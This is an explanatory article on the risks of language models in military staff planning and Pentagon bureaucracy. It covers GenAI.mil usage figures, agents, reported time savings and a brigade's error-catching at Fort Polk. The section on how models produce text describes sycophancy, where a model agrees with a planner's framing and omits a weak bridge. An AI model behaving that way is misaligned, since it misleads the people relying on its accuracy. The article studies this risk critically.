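# Risks of language models in routine military staff work and bureaucratic decision support

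## How a military staff works and what a language model does in it

A military staff is the group of officers and civilians who gather information, draft plans and papers, and advise a commander or senior official. Much of its output is text, such as orders, supply estimates, personnel reports, policy drafts and answers to legislators. Armed forces now produce some of this text with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, its general-purpose platform for commercial models. The risks are mostly mundane. For example, a model's summary may leave out a condition, or its draft may cite a regulation that does not exist, and other people may then act on a document that contains the mistake.

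Staff officers help a commander make decisions and carry them out, but the heads of staff sections do not command. With the right authority, they may speak for the commander or issue orders in the commander's name, according to the United States Institute of Peace's handbook, *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*. A chief of staff, or an executive officer in smaller units, runs the staff from day to day. Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) describes the officers in charge of the main fields as reporting directly to that person. The sections are numbered 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations and 4 for logistics. The number follows an S in battalions and brigades, a G in divisions and corps, and a J in joint headquarters, so a brigade's logistics officer is its S4. Most staffs have at least six sections and some have nine, according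 to ARSOF History, a publication on the history of US Army special operations.

### From a mission to an order

US Army staffs use the military decision-making process to turn an order from a higher headquarters into an order for their own units. It has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and production of the order. The process produces an operations order, the formal document that sets out what subordinate units are to do, when and how.

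When a division orders one of its brigades to attack, the brigade staff collects the division's order, maps and intelligence, and each section updates its running estimate, a standing record of the facts and assumptions in its own field. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) uses fuel to illustrate how the staff reasons from these facts. In its example, the brigade has 200,000 gallons on hand, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff should therefore ask higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and draw a limit of advance, a line beyond which units may not go, in case the fuel comes late.

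The staff does this work under time pressure. As a rule, the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, which have their own planning to do. If the attack is 48 hours away, the brigade staff has at most 16 hours to issue its order. While it plans, the staff also sends out short warning orders so that units can start to prepare, the first of them before mission analysis begins. Subordinates may therefore be acting on an early document while the staff is still correcting it.

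Mission analysis is the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks. Some tasks are explicit in the division's order, and the staff has to infer others. For example, if the order is to seize a town on the far bank of a river, somebody has to notice that the brigade must cross the river and has no bridging equipment. Meanwhile, the intelligence section analyses the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population, and the rest of the plan depends on this analysis.

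The U.S. Army lets planners adopt an assumption if it is likely to be true and planning cannot continue without it. Leaders then treat it as a fact, though they are supposed to keep testing it. In the Army's example, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That assumption depends on several smaller ones about loading and travel time, usable ports and airfields, the weather, and enemy interference. A planner who reads only "available in 30 days" cannot see them, and the Army warns that an unstated assumption is often more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong.

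The staff then develops courses of action, or candidate plans. It war-games each plan against the enemy's probable responses and compares the results, and the commander chooses one. When time is very short, the commander may tell the staff to develop only one plan.

A staff largely assembles the order from material it has already written. The description of the chosen course of action becomes the order's concept of operations, and the running estimates become the starting point for its annexes. One planner usually compiles the sections' contributions. The Army advises staffs to write every earlier product in a form that transfers easily into the order, because there is seldom time to write anything twice. A sentence about fuel written in the first hour of planning can therefore reach the final order unchanged.

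The staff reviews an order in two ways before the commander signs it. In reconciliation, the staff checks that the base order and its attachments are complete and agree with one another; one accepted technique is for a single senior officer to read all of them. In the crosswalk, the staff compares the order with those of higher and neighbouring headquarters. Both reviews are good at finding contradictions but are not designed to find a false statement that every document repeats, so a wrong fuel figure that appears in both the base order and the logistics annex would pass. The commander then approves the order, normally signing only the base document, though the Army says commanders should review the attachments too. Finally, subordinate leaders brief their understanding of the order back to the commander.

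### The same route in a ministry

Civilian defence offices handle documents in much the same way but use different names for the stages. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances*, the office responsible for a Pentagon policy document circulates a draft for formal coordination. Other offices enter their comments on a standard form, and the drafters revise. If there is a second round and the first was contentious, the drafters can attach the old form to show how they dealt with each objection. The document then goes up to a senior official with an action memo, a short paper asking for a decision or signature. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can approve the most senior class of directive, according to the department's *List of Approval and Signature Authorities for DoD Issuance Actions* (2023).

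Each letter or report to Congress has a lead office and a due date, and the lead office coordinates it with other offices before it is signed. The Department of Defense's *Manual for Written Material* (2020) regulates these steps and even the document's margins. For the brigade's fuel request, the logistics section writes the draft, the operations section can check the quantity against the plan, someone with authority approves the request, and a higher headquarters weighs it against other units' requests. In each case, the person who signs relies on people who read a draft, and those people may be relying on a summary of records they have not opened.

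Staff can use a language model at nearly any point on this route. A planner might use one to summarise the division's order, list implied tasks, sketch courses of action, turn notes into an annex, or sort two hundred comments on a policy draft. Language models are best suited to text work of this kind. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) placed summarising and report drafting near the core of what models do, but expected jobs such as route planning and stock control to need other tools as well. Some staffs also use agents, which are language models set up to carry out a series of steps with their own instructions, documents and tools. An agent might read all the annexes of an order and list every conflict with the base document.

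### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

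Each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it. In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable.

A language model produces probable text, which is often true because much of what people write is true. It is less reliable when the facts are rare, recent or local, as many facts in staff work are. For example, a sentence about a brigade's fuel usually gives a quantity, a unit and a number of hours, and a model without the real figures can fill in believable ones. This is called fabrication or, more commonly, hallucination. It can be hard to spot, since a made-up paragraph number in a regulation looks like a real one. Fluent writing makes it harder, because a reader who would double-check a lieutenant's clumsy draft may see no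 reason to check a polished one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists confidently presented incorrect information and invented justifications for recommendations among the ways language models can mislead military users.

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got a different list of documents worth summarising, for no apparent reason. They considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military application.

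Giving the model the right documents helps a lot, because the text it predicts from then includes the true figure. Connecting it to a search tool or a calculator also helps a lot. Neither step guarantees a faithful summary, and the model may still shorten "the brigade can reach the river if the fuel arrives" to "the brigade can reach the river". A person therefore needs to validate the output, which means checking it against its sources before anyone uses it. Reading a draft to see whether it makes sense is a weaker test, but it is easy to confuse with validation when time is short.

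In a later stage of training, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model to predict a preference score, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This is a large part of why current models follow instructions well. But the score measures what people liked, and people tend to like answers that share their opinions. If raters reward agreement even slightly more than accuracy justifies, training will make the model agree more. Developers can counter this by instructing raters to reward correct answers, or by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. These methods are harder to apply to judgments such as whether a colonel's plan is good.

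Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view or framing at the expense of accuracy. If a planner asks why the northern route is better, the model may give an excellent case for it without mentioning that one of its bridges is weak.

### How people go wrong with the output

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person may act on wrong advice, as when a logistics officer reads in a model's summary that 24 hours of fuel will last 48 and cancels the request for more. A person may also miss a problem the machine failed to flag, as when an operations officer asks a model for the contradictions in a draft order, fixes the three it lists, and overlooks a fourth that it missed. Omissions are harder to guard against because they leave no false sentence for a reviewer to catch. CSET expects such biases to matter most in stressful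 situations. It also describes an organisational version, in which a headquarters gives a decision too little time or too few people because the tool makes it seem easy.

People also sometimes reject a machine's advice when it is right, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A staff officer who once caught a model inventing a reference might ignore its correct warning that two units are scheduled to use the same road at the same hour. This complicates training, because a lecture on the unreliability of language models could reduce automation bias but increase aversion. A commander wants staff to rely on a tool more for tasks where it is more accurate, and they can only do that if somebody has measured its accuracy. Defence organisations call this work test and evaluation, which means checking, before and after a system enters service, that it works and is fit for its use.

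Anchoring means staying close to the first answer one has seen, even when there are reasons to abandon it. If a model proposes an attack from the north in the first minute, the staff's three courses of action may all be versions of that attack. This can do harm even if the proposal is good, because courses of action are meant to give the commander a real choice.

Error propagation occurs when a mistake passes from one document or reviewer to the next until people treat it as established. The 48-hour fuel figure goes from a summary into the running estimate, then the logistics annex, and then the division's planning, where it carries a brigade's authority. Staffs spread errors this way long before they had computers. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, "errors committed early in the process become increasingly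 problematic as planning continues".

### Why routine papers matter

No single fuel estimate or comment matrix looks important enough to worry about, but a staff produces many of them and checks each only lightly. Suppose, for illustration, that a headquarters produces 1,000 papers a month, 2 per cent contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors. Two bad papers get through. If a language model doubles the output at the same error rate, and the busier reviewers catch only 80 per cent of the errors, eight get through. If the model also halves the error rate, four get through, which is still twice the original number. A more accurate tool that left reviewers enough time to check could instead reduce the number. The fair comparison is with what the same staff would have produced unaided, which would also have contained errors.

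The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that units had lost much of their ability to carry out the military decision-making process in detail, and that they often left out whole steps under time pressure. Eight years later, one of its analysts was still trying to reverse poor results in exercises. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, urged staffs not to treat the method as box-ticking and observed that those who had trained hard in it beforehand did better. A tool that writes a presentable mission analysis in a minute is attractive to staffs that are out of practice, but they are also the least able to tell whether the analysis is right.

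Routine reports also inform decisions made at much higher levels. The best-known case is the American body count in Vietnam. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts that units exaggerated enemy dead and played down their own losses to please their superiors, while officials in Washington used the totals to measure progress in the war. In a later historical study, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. The false figures came from people under pressure, not from a machine, and the reporting system added them up.

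Targeting and weapons raise different problems from staff work. Software that recognises targets or guides a missile works largely from sensor data, sometimes in seconds, and its failures can kill immediately. People read a staff paper before anyone acts on it, so the main safeguard is how well they read it. The two areas overlap, however, because the US Army runs targeting alongside the decision-making process and an operations order includes a plan for artillery and air strikes. A false assumption in an ordinary planning document about where the enemy or civilians are can end up in that plan.

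## What official records show about use

Most public information about staff use of language models comes from American officials' speeches, press releases and testimony to Congress. These officials are also promoting the tools, so they mainly report growth and time saved. Their figures cover only the US Department of Defense, not staffs in Britain, the Netherlands, Australia, China or NATO's headquarters.

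### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The 80,000 people officials often cite as the starting point for growth in use were using older tools. In Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, says that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that they had "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other offices. GenAI.mil itself started from zero. Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business, said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that it gained 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month.

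Most later figures are running totals of everyone who has ever used the platform. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million "unique users" in early February 2026. In April Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, put the total at 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. By late June over 1.6 million people had used it, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office's *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026). All of these totals would still include someone who logged in only once, in December. The figure of 3 million, which also appears often, is the number of people with access, though OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel".

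The most confusing figure is 1.5 million users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at the Hudson Institute on 12 June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil, up from 80,000 at its launch. Neither figure holds up. Michael had already used the 1.5 million figure in May, when *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported it as the department's total number of AI users and put GenAI.mil's users at 1.3 million. In September, Mazol estimated that only about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day".

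The number of prompts also makes 1.5 million daily users very unlikely. In May the Pentagon's research and engineering office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months, or two a week. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days. Use surely varies widely, from people who tried the tool once to people who work with it all day.

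The highest figure dates from late September. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed it to a top defence official. Two days earlier, Mazol had said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. The number of people who used it in one week cannot exceed the total, so at least one of the figures is out of date or counts something else. Mazol's is probably out of date, because Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had reported the same 1.7 million at the start of July, and the department had added two popular models since then. The weekly figure may also count a person twice if they use two models. If it does mean 2 million different people, about two-thirds of those with access used GenAI.mil that week.

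### Which models staffs can use, and for what information

GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini for almost nine months. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok for Government, a version of the model from Elon Musk's xAI. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but security testing took most of the summer, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

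The department has cleared all three for Impact Level 5, its highest cloud-security level for unclassified data. Staff can therefore enter restricted but unclassified information, such as many personnel and contract records, but not a secret operations order. The Department of Defense, which the administration has renamed the Department of War by executive order, says that ChatGPT Mil is for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want people to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. But Mazol said in September that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring their use closer to operations.

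Model versions change quickly. GenAI.mil users got Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, about eight weeks after Google's commercial customers. ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 Terra, and DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. New versions usually make fewer mistakes, but they may make different ones, so what staff have learned about where a model goes wrong can go out of date within months.

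Access to three models could help users check answers. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". If a planner asks all three for the regulation on moving fuel by rail and gets three different paragraph numbers, at least two are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the planner gives all three a supply report with a wrong total, they will probably all repeat it. The planner will find that error only by checking the depot's records.

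The department had planned to offer a fourth model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. Military planners were still using them in March, including in the Middle East, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. In late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the related actions were "illegal and baseless". Claude was still not on the platform when ChatGPT and Grok were added a few days later.

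An office that had built its routines around Claude had to rewrite its prompts and learn another model's weaknesses because of the order. Officials now say they want to avoid depending on a single supplier, and having three makes another sudden loss less disruptive.

### The agents that staff have built

In the spring of 2026, the Department of War added Agent Designer, a Google tool for building agents. A user describes the job in ordinary language and the tool sets up the agent. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, officials suggested agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos or analyse financial data. Users can share an agent with their team.

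By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, users had built over 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one person using one agent once. That averages about 11 sessions per agent, though a popular agent might have thousands in a week and many were probably experiments that nobody opened again. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week. The average since launch was more than 220,000 a week, so use had probably fallen somewhat after an initial burst.

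Later counts of agents are inconsistent. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 agents. In June his office wrote of "hundreds of thousands", and about a week later Stanley said there were more than 100,000. Some of these figures may include every agent ever created, and others only those in regular use.

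Some of the most popular agents do standard staff work, drafting after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates of what an operation would require. Staff estimates are more sensitive because planners reuse them in the operations order. An error in a shared agent's instructions can also affect everyone who uses it. If its creator tells it to assume peacetime fuel consumption, every staff estimate it drafts for a combat operation will understate the fuel needed, and each user will see only one plausible document. Users are supposed to review the output before they submit it, but they may never have read the agent's instructions.

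Officials answer such worries partly by pointing to the agents' formal authorisation to operate. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said the authorisation demonstrates "rigorous security controls for handling DoW information". Those controls protect the data that goes into an agent, but separate test and evaluation is needed to establish whether its fuel estimate is correct.

Some agents help people find and apply rules. Stanley told Congress that they search the U.S. Code, the collected federal statutes, to meet legislative requirements "in record time", and give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. He described them as replacing "static manuals". An agent is faster to search than a manual, but it may give two officers different answers to a question that a manual would answer the same way for both, and a busy officer may not check the original rule.

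The department has also moved GAMECHANGER, its main search tool for policy documents, to GenAI.mil. The tool covers more than 50,000 documents, and the Chief Digital and AI Office says it often cuts research from months to hours. This helps an office drafting a new Pentagon policy, which has to find every existing directive that the draft might contradict. But if the search misses one, reviewers may not notice.

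The department is also testing agents on the paperwork for approving software. The approval, called an authority to operate, can take up to two years, by which time the software may be obsolete. Edwards reported that, according to Stanley, generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks and spare people from typing "massive pages of documents every time". If it works, new tools will reach staffs sooner, but the reviewers who decide whether a system is safe to use would then rely on documents that a model had partly written.

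### From 200 hours to five, and other reported savings

The best-known claim about GenAI.mil is that it cuts the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. It comes from Michael's appearance at the Hudson Institute in June, where he was imagining what employees say when they discover the tool. One imaginary employee, who has to report to Congress every year, loads all the papers into GenAI.mil and gets a draft in five hours that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". DefenseScoop's account of the speech identifies no report, office or measurement, so the numbers are only an illustration as they stand. They might come from a real case, since Michael also said that the department does case studies of use.

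The two numbers may also cover different work. If the 200 hours include coordination with other offices and the five hours cover only a first draft, the comparison greatly overstates the saving. Checking the draft also takes time. If the source papers ran to 600 pages, for example, and a careful reader got through 40 an hour, reading them once would take 15 hours, three times the claimed total for the whole job. An expert who already knows the papers could check the draft much faster, so the saving may still be large for a report that the same team writes every year.

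In April, Glassman described what seems to be a real report, though he did not name it. The team responsible had lost people, and he told them to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". About a week later, they said it was the best report they had written in five years. This claim is stronger than Michael's because it covers quality as well as speed, but it is the team's opinion of its own work, passed on by a manager who was promoting the tool. A team that has lost experienced people also has a greater need for a drafting tool, while fewer of its members remember what last year's report told Congress.

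The Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, gave two more specific cases in April, Nextgov reported. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, used generative AI to draft statements of work, which tell contractors what to do and to what standard. Drafting time fell "from weeks to hours", which helped the laboratory secure $1 million in last-minute funding for modernisation. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build an automated database for managing personnel and accounts. The work took three months instead of several years, and the database saves an estimated ten weeks of labour a year.

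The logistics case is persuasive about speed because the money had a deadline, and even a perfect document would have been worthless after it passed. The quality of the statements of work will become clear only when contractors carry them out. If a draft leaves out a requirement to calibrate the new equipment, for instance, the contractor can finish the job without doing so, and the laboratory may have to pay again. In the Navy case, nobody did the project the old way, so the figure of several years is only an estimate, and people often misjudge how long such projects take.

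There is less evidence for other uses. The evidence on contracting includes a photograph of a contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas, who, according to the caption, uses generative AI "to streamline contract support". An OpenAI official suggested that logisticians could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements, but the tool was not yet available.

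According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, leaders across the armed forces use language models to help write evaluations, awards, counselling statements and memos. The commentary bases this claim on "a quick Google search". The practice is probably common, since these documents are frequent and follow set forms. It should be better documented because evaluations influence promotions. If a supervisor uses a model to turn three dull facts about a sergeant into a glowing paragraph, that sergeant may gain an advantage over another whose supervisor wrote plainly.

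### Pressure to use the tools

Kliger called the growth of GenAI.mil "organic" and said that the department does not prescribe how people use it. But in his launch message, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the entire workforce to learn the tool and start using it in their work "immediately", according to Lopez. He wanted AI in their "battle rhythm every single day". Posters around the Pentagon also encouraged staff to use it, according to Joint Base San Antonio. A little over a week after the launch, DefenseScoop found that service members and officials had mixed reactions and many questions.

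In April, Glassman said the department was encouraging people to use the tool and that "they're pressurized to use it". He also told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Part of the pressure came from the workload, because many civilians had left through a deferred resignation programme and the war with Iran had added to it. Some people no doubt find the tool excellent, but a rising number of users partly reflects pressure from bosses and a shortage of staff.

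Hegseth also directed personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. Using GenAI.mil and checking its outputs both take time from the same working day. An officer with a report due at five o'clock can easily show that they used the tool, but may never be asked whether they opened the cited documents.

Training has reached only a small share of users. Stanley testified in May that 30,000 people had been trained, about 2.5 per cent of the more than 1.2 million users. In June Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and there was still a waiting list. The department also offers free on-demand training. Many employees had already used commercial chatbots at home, but that does not teach a logistics officer which errors to look for in a supply estimate.

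Michael acknowledged that there is "risk in everything" and compared the rules for AI to those for a web browser, which also forbid certain searches and uses. The comparison works for misuse, such as entering information that the system is not cleared to hold, but it does not cover a well-meaning user who asks a proper question and gets a false answer. Someone who finds a claim on a website can usually see who published it, whereas a model's draft goes out under the office's name, and the next reader may not know that a model wrote it.

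In March 2026 Defense One reported "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users' judgment sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official suggested that "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the hurry to deploy the models. This is modest evidence, since the official had left the service and was partly guessing, and the department may have had unpublished internal studies. NATO had similar concerns about its own officers. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the alliance's transformation command, said that with more AI use you "will use your brain in a different way" and that users need to be able to criticise its output.

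The department cannot rely on suppliers to do this monitoring. Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan a raid into Venezuela in January. The former official also guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users day to day.

Some work on reliability was under way by April, when a deputy to Stanley praised the department's test and evaluation team for examining "the safety, the trust, the reliability" of workflows that use AI. Such tests can find a faulty agent, but the department would have to study its officers to find out whether they have stopped reading annexes because the agent summarises them.

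### Accuracy, checking time and consequences

Glassman did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared the task to measuring how much time people saved when they replaced typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. He is right that general gains in office work are hard to measure, but the comparison does not hold for accuracy because a language model, unlike a word processor, can add a fuel figure that its user never typed.

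Even a genuine saving for one person may be a loss for the organisation:

net hours saved = drafting hours saved − extra checking hours − hours spent correcting errors later

Suppose an agent cuts the time to draft a staff estimate from six hours to one. The author reports a saving of five hours, however much work the draft creates for others. If the draft is clean and easy to check, nearly all of that saving is real. But if three reviewers each spend an extra hour tracing unfamiliar references, and a subordinate unit spends four hours undoing an error the reviewers missed, the organisation loses two hours overall.

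User satisfaction has a similar weakness. Glassman said that in five months of daily use he could not recall ever wishing he had not used GenAI.mil. That is good evidence that he finds it helpful, but people regret only the mistakes they discover. A reader may never notice that a summary left out a condition, and the mistake may turn up months later in another office, where nobody connects it with the model.

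The department could learn much more from material it already has. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories and lets users upload the documents they are working from, according to CDO Magazine. Auditors could sample finished papers written with the tool, compare each with its sources and count the serious errors. They could do the same for papers staff wrote unaided and record how long both kinds took to check. They could also follow a few errors to see whether anyone acted on them.

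## First-hand accounts from planning staffs

Officers who plan with language models have described mistakes that the official usage figures do not show. The most detailed account comes from three captains in the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. In April 2026 the brigade took its AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), published that month on the website of West Point's Modern War Institute, reports that the staff produced three complete operations orders there, each in about 23 hours.

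### The five jobs the Fort Polk brigade gave to AI

When an order arrived from the division, the staff fed it into a tool that pulled out the brigade's tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade could then send its battalions a warning order within an hour. Another tool drafted the mission analysis, so the operations officer had a structured draft to correct instead of a folder of marked-up notes.

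The captains thought the most important use of AI was turning speech into an order. Twelve hours into planning a defence, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through the plan at the map for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later, a tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the operations order. AI also drafted timelines and synchronisation matrices (tables of what each unit does at each stage), which saved the staff much of the work of updating them as the plan changed. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write awkward questions about the plan and took them to a staff meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through the enemy's obstacles 30 minutes early.

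Some of these jobs are much easier to check than others. The plans officer can read the draft order and see whether it matches what he said an hour ago. But to check whether a tool missed a task in the division's order, someone has to read the whole order, which is the work the tool was meant to save. The captains say the extraction was "less error-prone than manual scanning" but give no error count for either method.

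Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, transcribed a press call in which the brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, described the same exercise. Bell said a warning order took under half an hour. He said the staff spent the time it saved on war-gaming, which averaged a little over four hours, and that the brigade finished its order for the defence 72 hours ahead of time. This let the battalions rehearse, build every obstacle in the plan and add more. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) attributed the 72 hours to the battalions' orders, though in the transcript Bell seems to mean the brigade's.

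The extra time was probably real and useful, but it is harder to say how much of it came from AI. Bell compared his brigade with what he said "normally" happens at Fort Polk, and nobody ran the same exercise with an unaided staff. His staff had also spent a year working AI into its planning, with each section building its own bot, and any staff that spends a year improving how it writes orders is likely to get faster.

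### The errors the section chiefs caught

The captains saw four kinds of error in the tools' output and warn that any of them could have led to friendly fire, a missed meeting between units, or a badly timed attack. They do not describe individual cases, so the examples here are only illustrations.

The tools sometimes gave the wrong unit designation. The designations of two battalions in the same regiment can differ by a single digit, as 1-506 and 2-506 do. If an order sends the wrong battalion to hold a bridge, the right one goes somewhere else, and a supply convoy may find the bridge unguarded. Two friendly units may also meet where neither expects the other.

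They also swapped phase lines, the lines on a map, often along a road or stream, that commanders use to control an advance. For example, a battalion might be ordered to stop at Phase Line Blue until its own artillery has finished firing on the ground ahead, then advance to Phase Line Red. If the draft swaps the two names, the battalion would advance past Blue into that fire.

Phase lines are one type of control measure, the lines, points and areas that keep units coordinated. The tools invented control measure names that sounded plausible but were not in the original order. A company told to meet another at an imaginary checkpoint would normally call and ask where it was. But Bell had trained his units to stay off the radio to avoid detection, and said a company might be silent for as long as eight hours. The two commanders might each have to guess where the checkpoint was, and they might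 guess differently.

Finally, calculations of how long a movement would take were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A small mistake can produce an error of that size. One of Bell's battalions moved more than 17 kilometres around Geronimo undetected. That distance takes 5 hours and 40 minutes at 3 kilometres an hour, and about 4 hours and 50 minutes at 3.5. If the artillery fires on the earlier schedule and the battalion moves at the slower speed, the enemy has 50 minutes to recover before the attack arrives. The executive officer's question about a breach 30 minutes early was also designed to expose this kind of mismatch.

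*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023), which described a pilot at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, had already noted that language models tended to struggle with distances and counting. Tadross worked for Scale AI, the company that built the pilot's model, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults. Models have improved greatly since then, and a calculator fixes the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the right marching speed for the terrain and conditions, such as a swamp at night.

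An invented checkpoint is probably the easiest of these errors to catch, because a clerk or a simple program can compare every name in the draft with the names on the map. A wrong time is much harder to spot because it looks like any other time, and a reviewer has to redo the calculation to find it. Comparing the documents will not reveal the error if the same tool has copied it into all of them.

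The captains say their section chiefs caught the errors because of "training and discipline, not luck". That may well be true of those errors, but the captains do not report how many there were, how many each section checked for, or whether others reached the battalions. A staff that caught 20 errors would have had the same experience whether its chiefs caught 90 per cent of the total and missed about two, or caught 50 per cent and missed another 20.

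A staff can estimate what it missed by having two people check the same order separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors, so about one remains. The method assumes that the two reviewers' chances of finding an error are independent. If some errors are hard for everybody to see, the true number is higher.

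The list is credible because the captains are enthusiastic about the tools and want other brigades to use them "aggressively", so they had little reason to invent faults. Bell, speaking two months later, mentioned none of these errors. He also described a use that would be even harder to check. The intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 reports from drone sensors in ten days, or over 100 an hour. Probably nobody would have known if it left an important report out of a summary.

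The captains also worried that their tools relied on an unclassified network with a working connection. In a war, the enemy would try to cut that connection, and much of the material would be classified. They want staffs to rehearse planning without AI, and they think that before a brigade adopts the tools, it should name who validates each type of document.

### Why the staff wrote its own courses of action

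The brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action. The plans officer worked them out at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The captains call this "the most important finding from the rotation", but it was a choice they made, and neither they nor Bell describes a test in which officers judged a model's plans. The brigade may have run such a test during its year of preparation. Still, these accounts are weak evidence about how good a model's plans would have been.

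The captains and their commander also give different reasons. Bell gave the technical reason that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". A model that fails to account for a ridge blocking the view from a road will put the machine guns in the wrong place. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, found a related problem in a planning application, which gave inconsistent outputs and handled maps and graphics poorly. If poor spatial understanding is the main objection, it could weaken as models get better at reading maps.

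The captains' reason would still apply after such an improvement. They think officers are commissioned partly to decide where to concentrate the brigade's strength and what risks to accept. This is a strong argument against letting a model choose the plan or sign the order, but a weaker one against letting it suggest a fourth option after the staff has thought of three, since the commander would still choose. Anchoring may be the better argument against such suggestions, but only if the staff sees the model's plan before developing its own.

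Both accounts do recommend using AI to criticise plans that people have made. Bell's staff used it to "red team" courses of action, which means looking for weaknesses as an enemy would. An officer who knows the ground can dismiss a bad criticism in a minute, but a weakness that the model misses can do far more harm.

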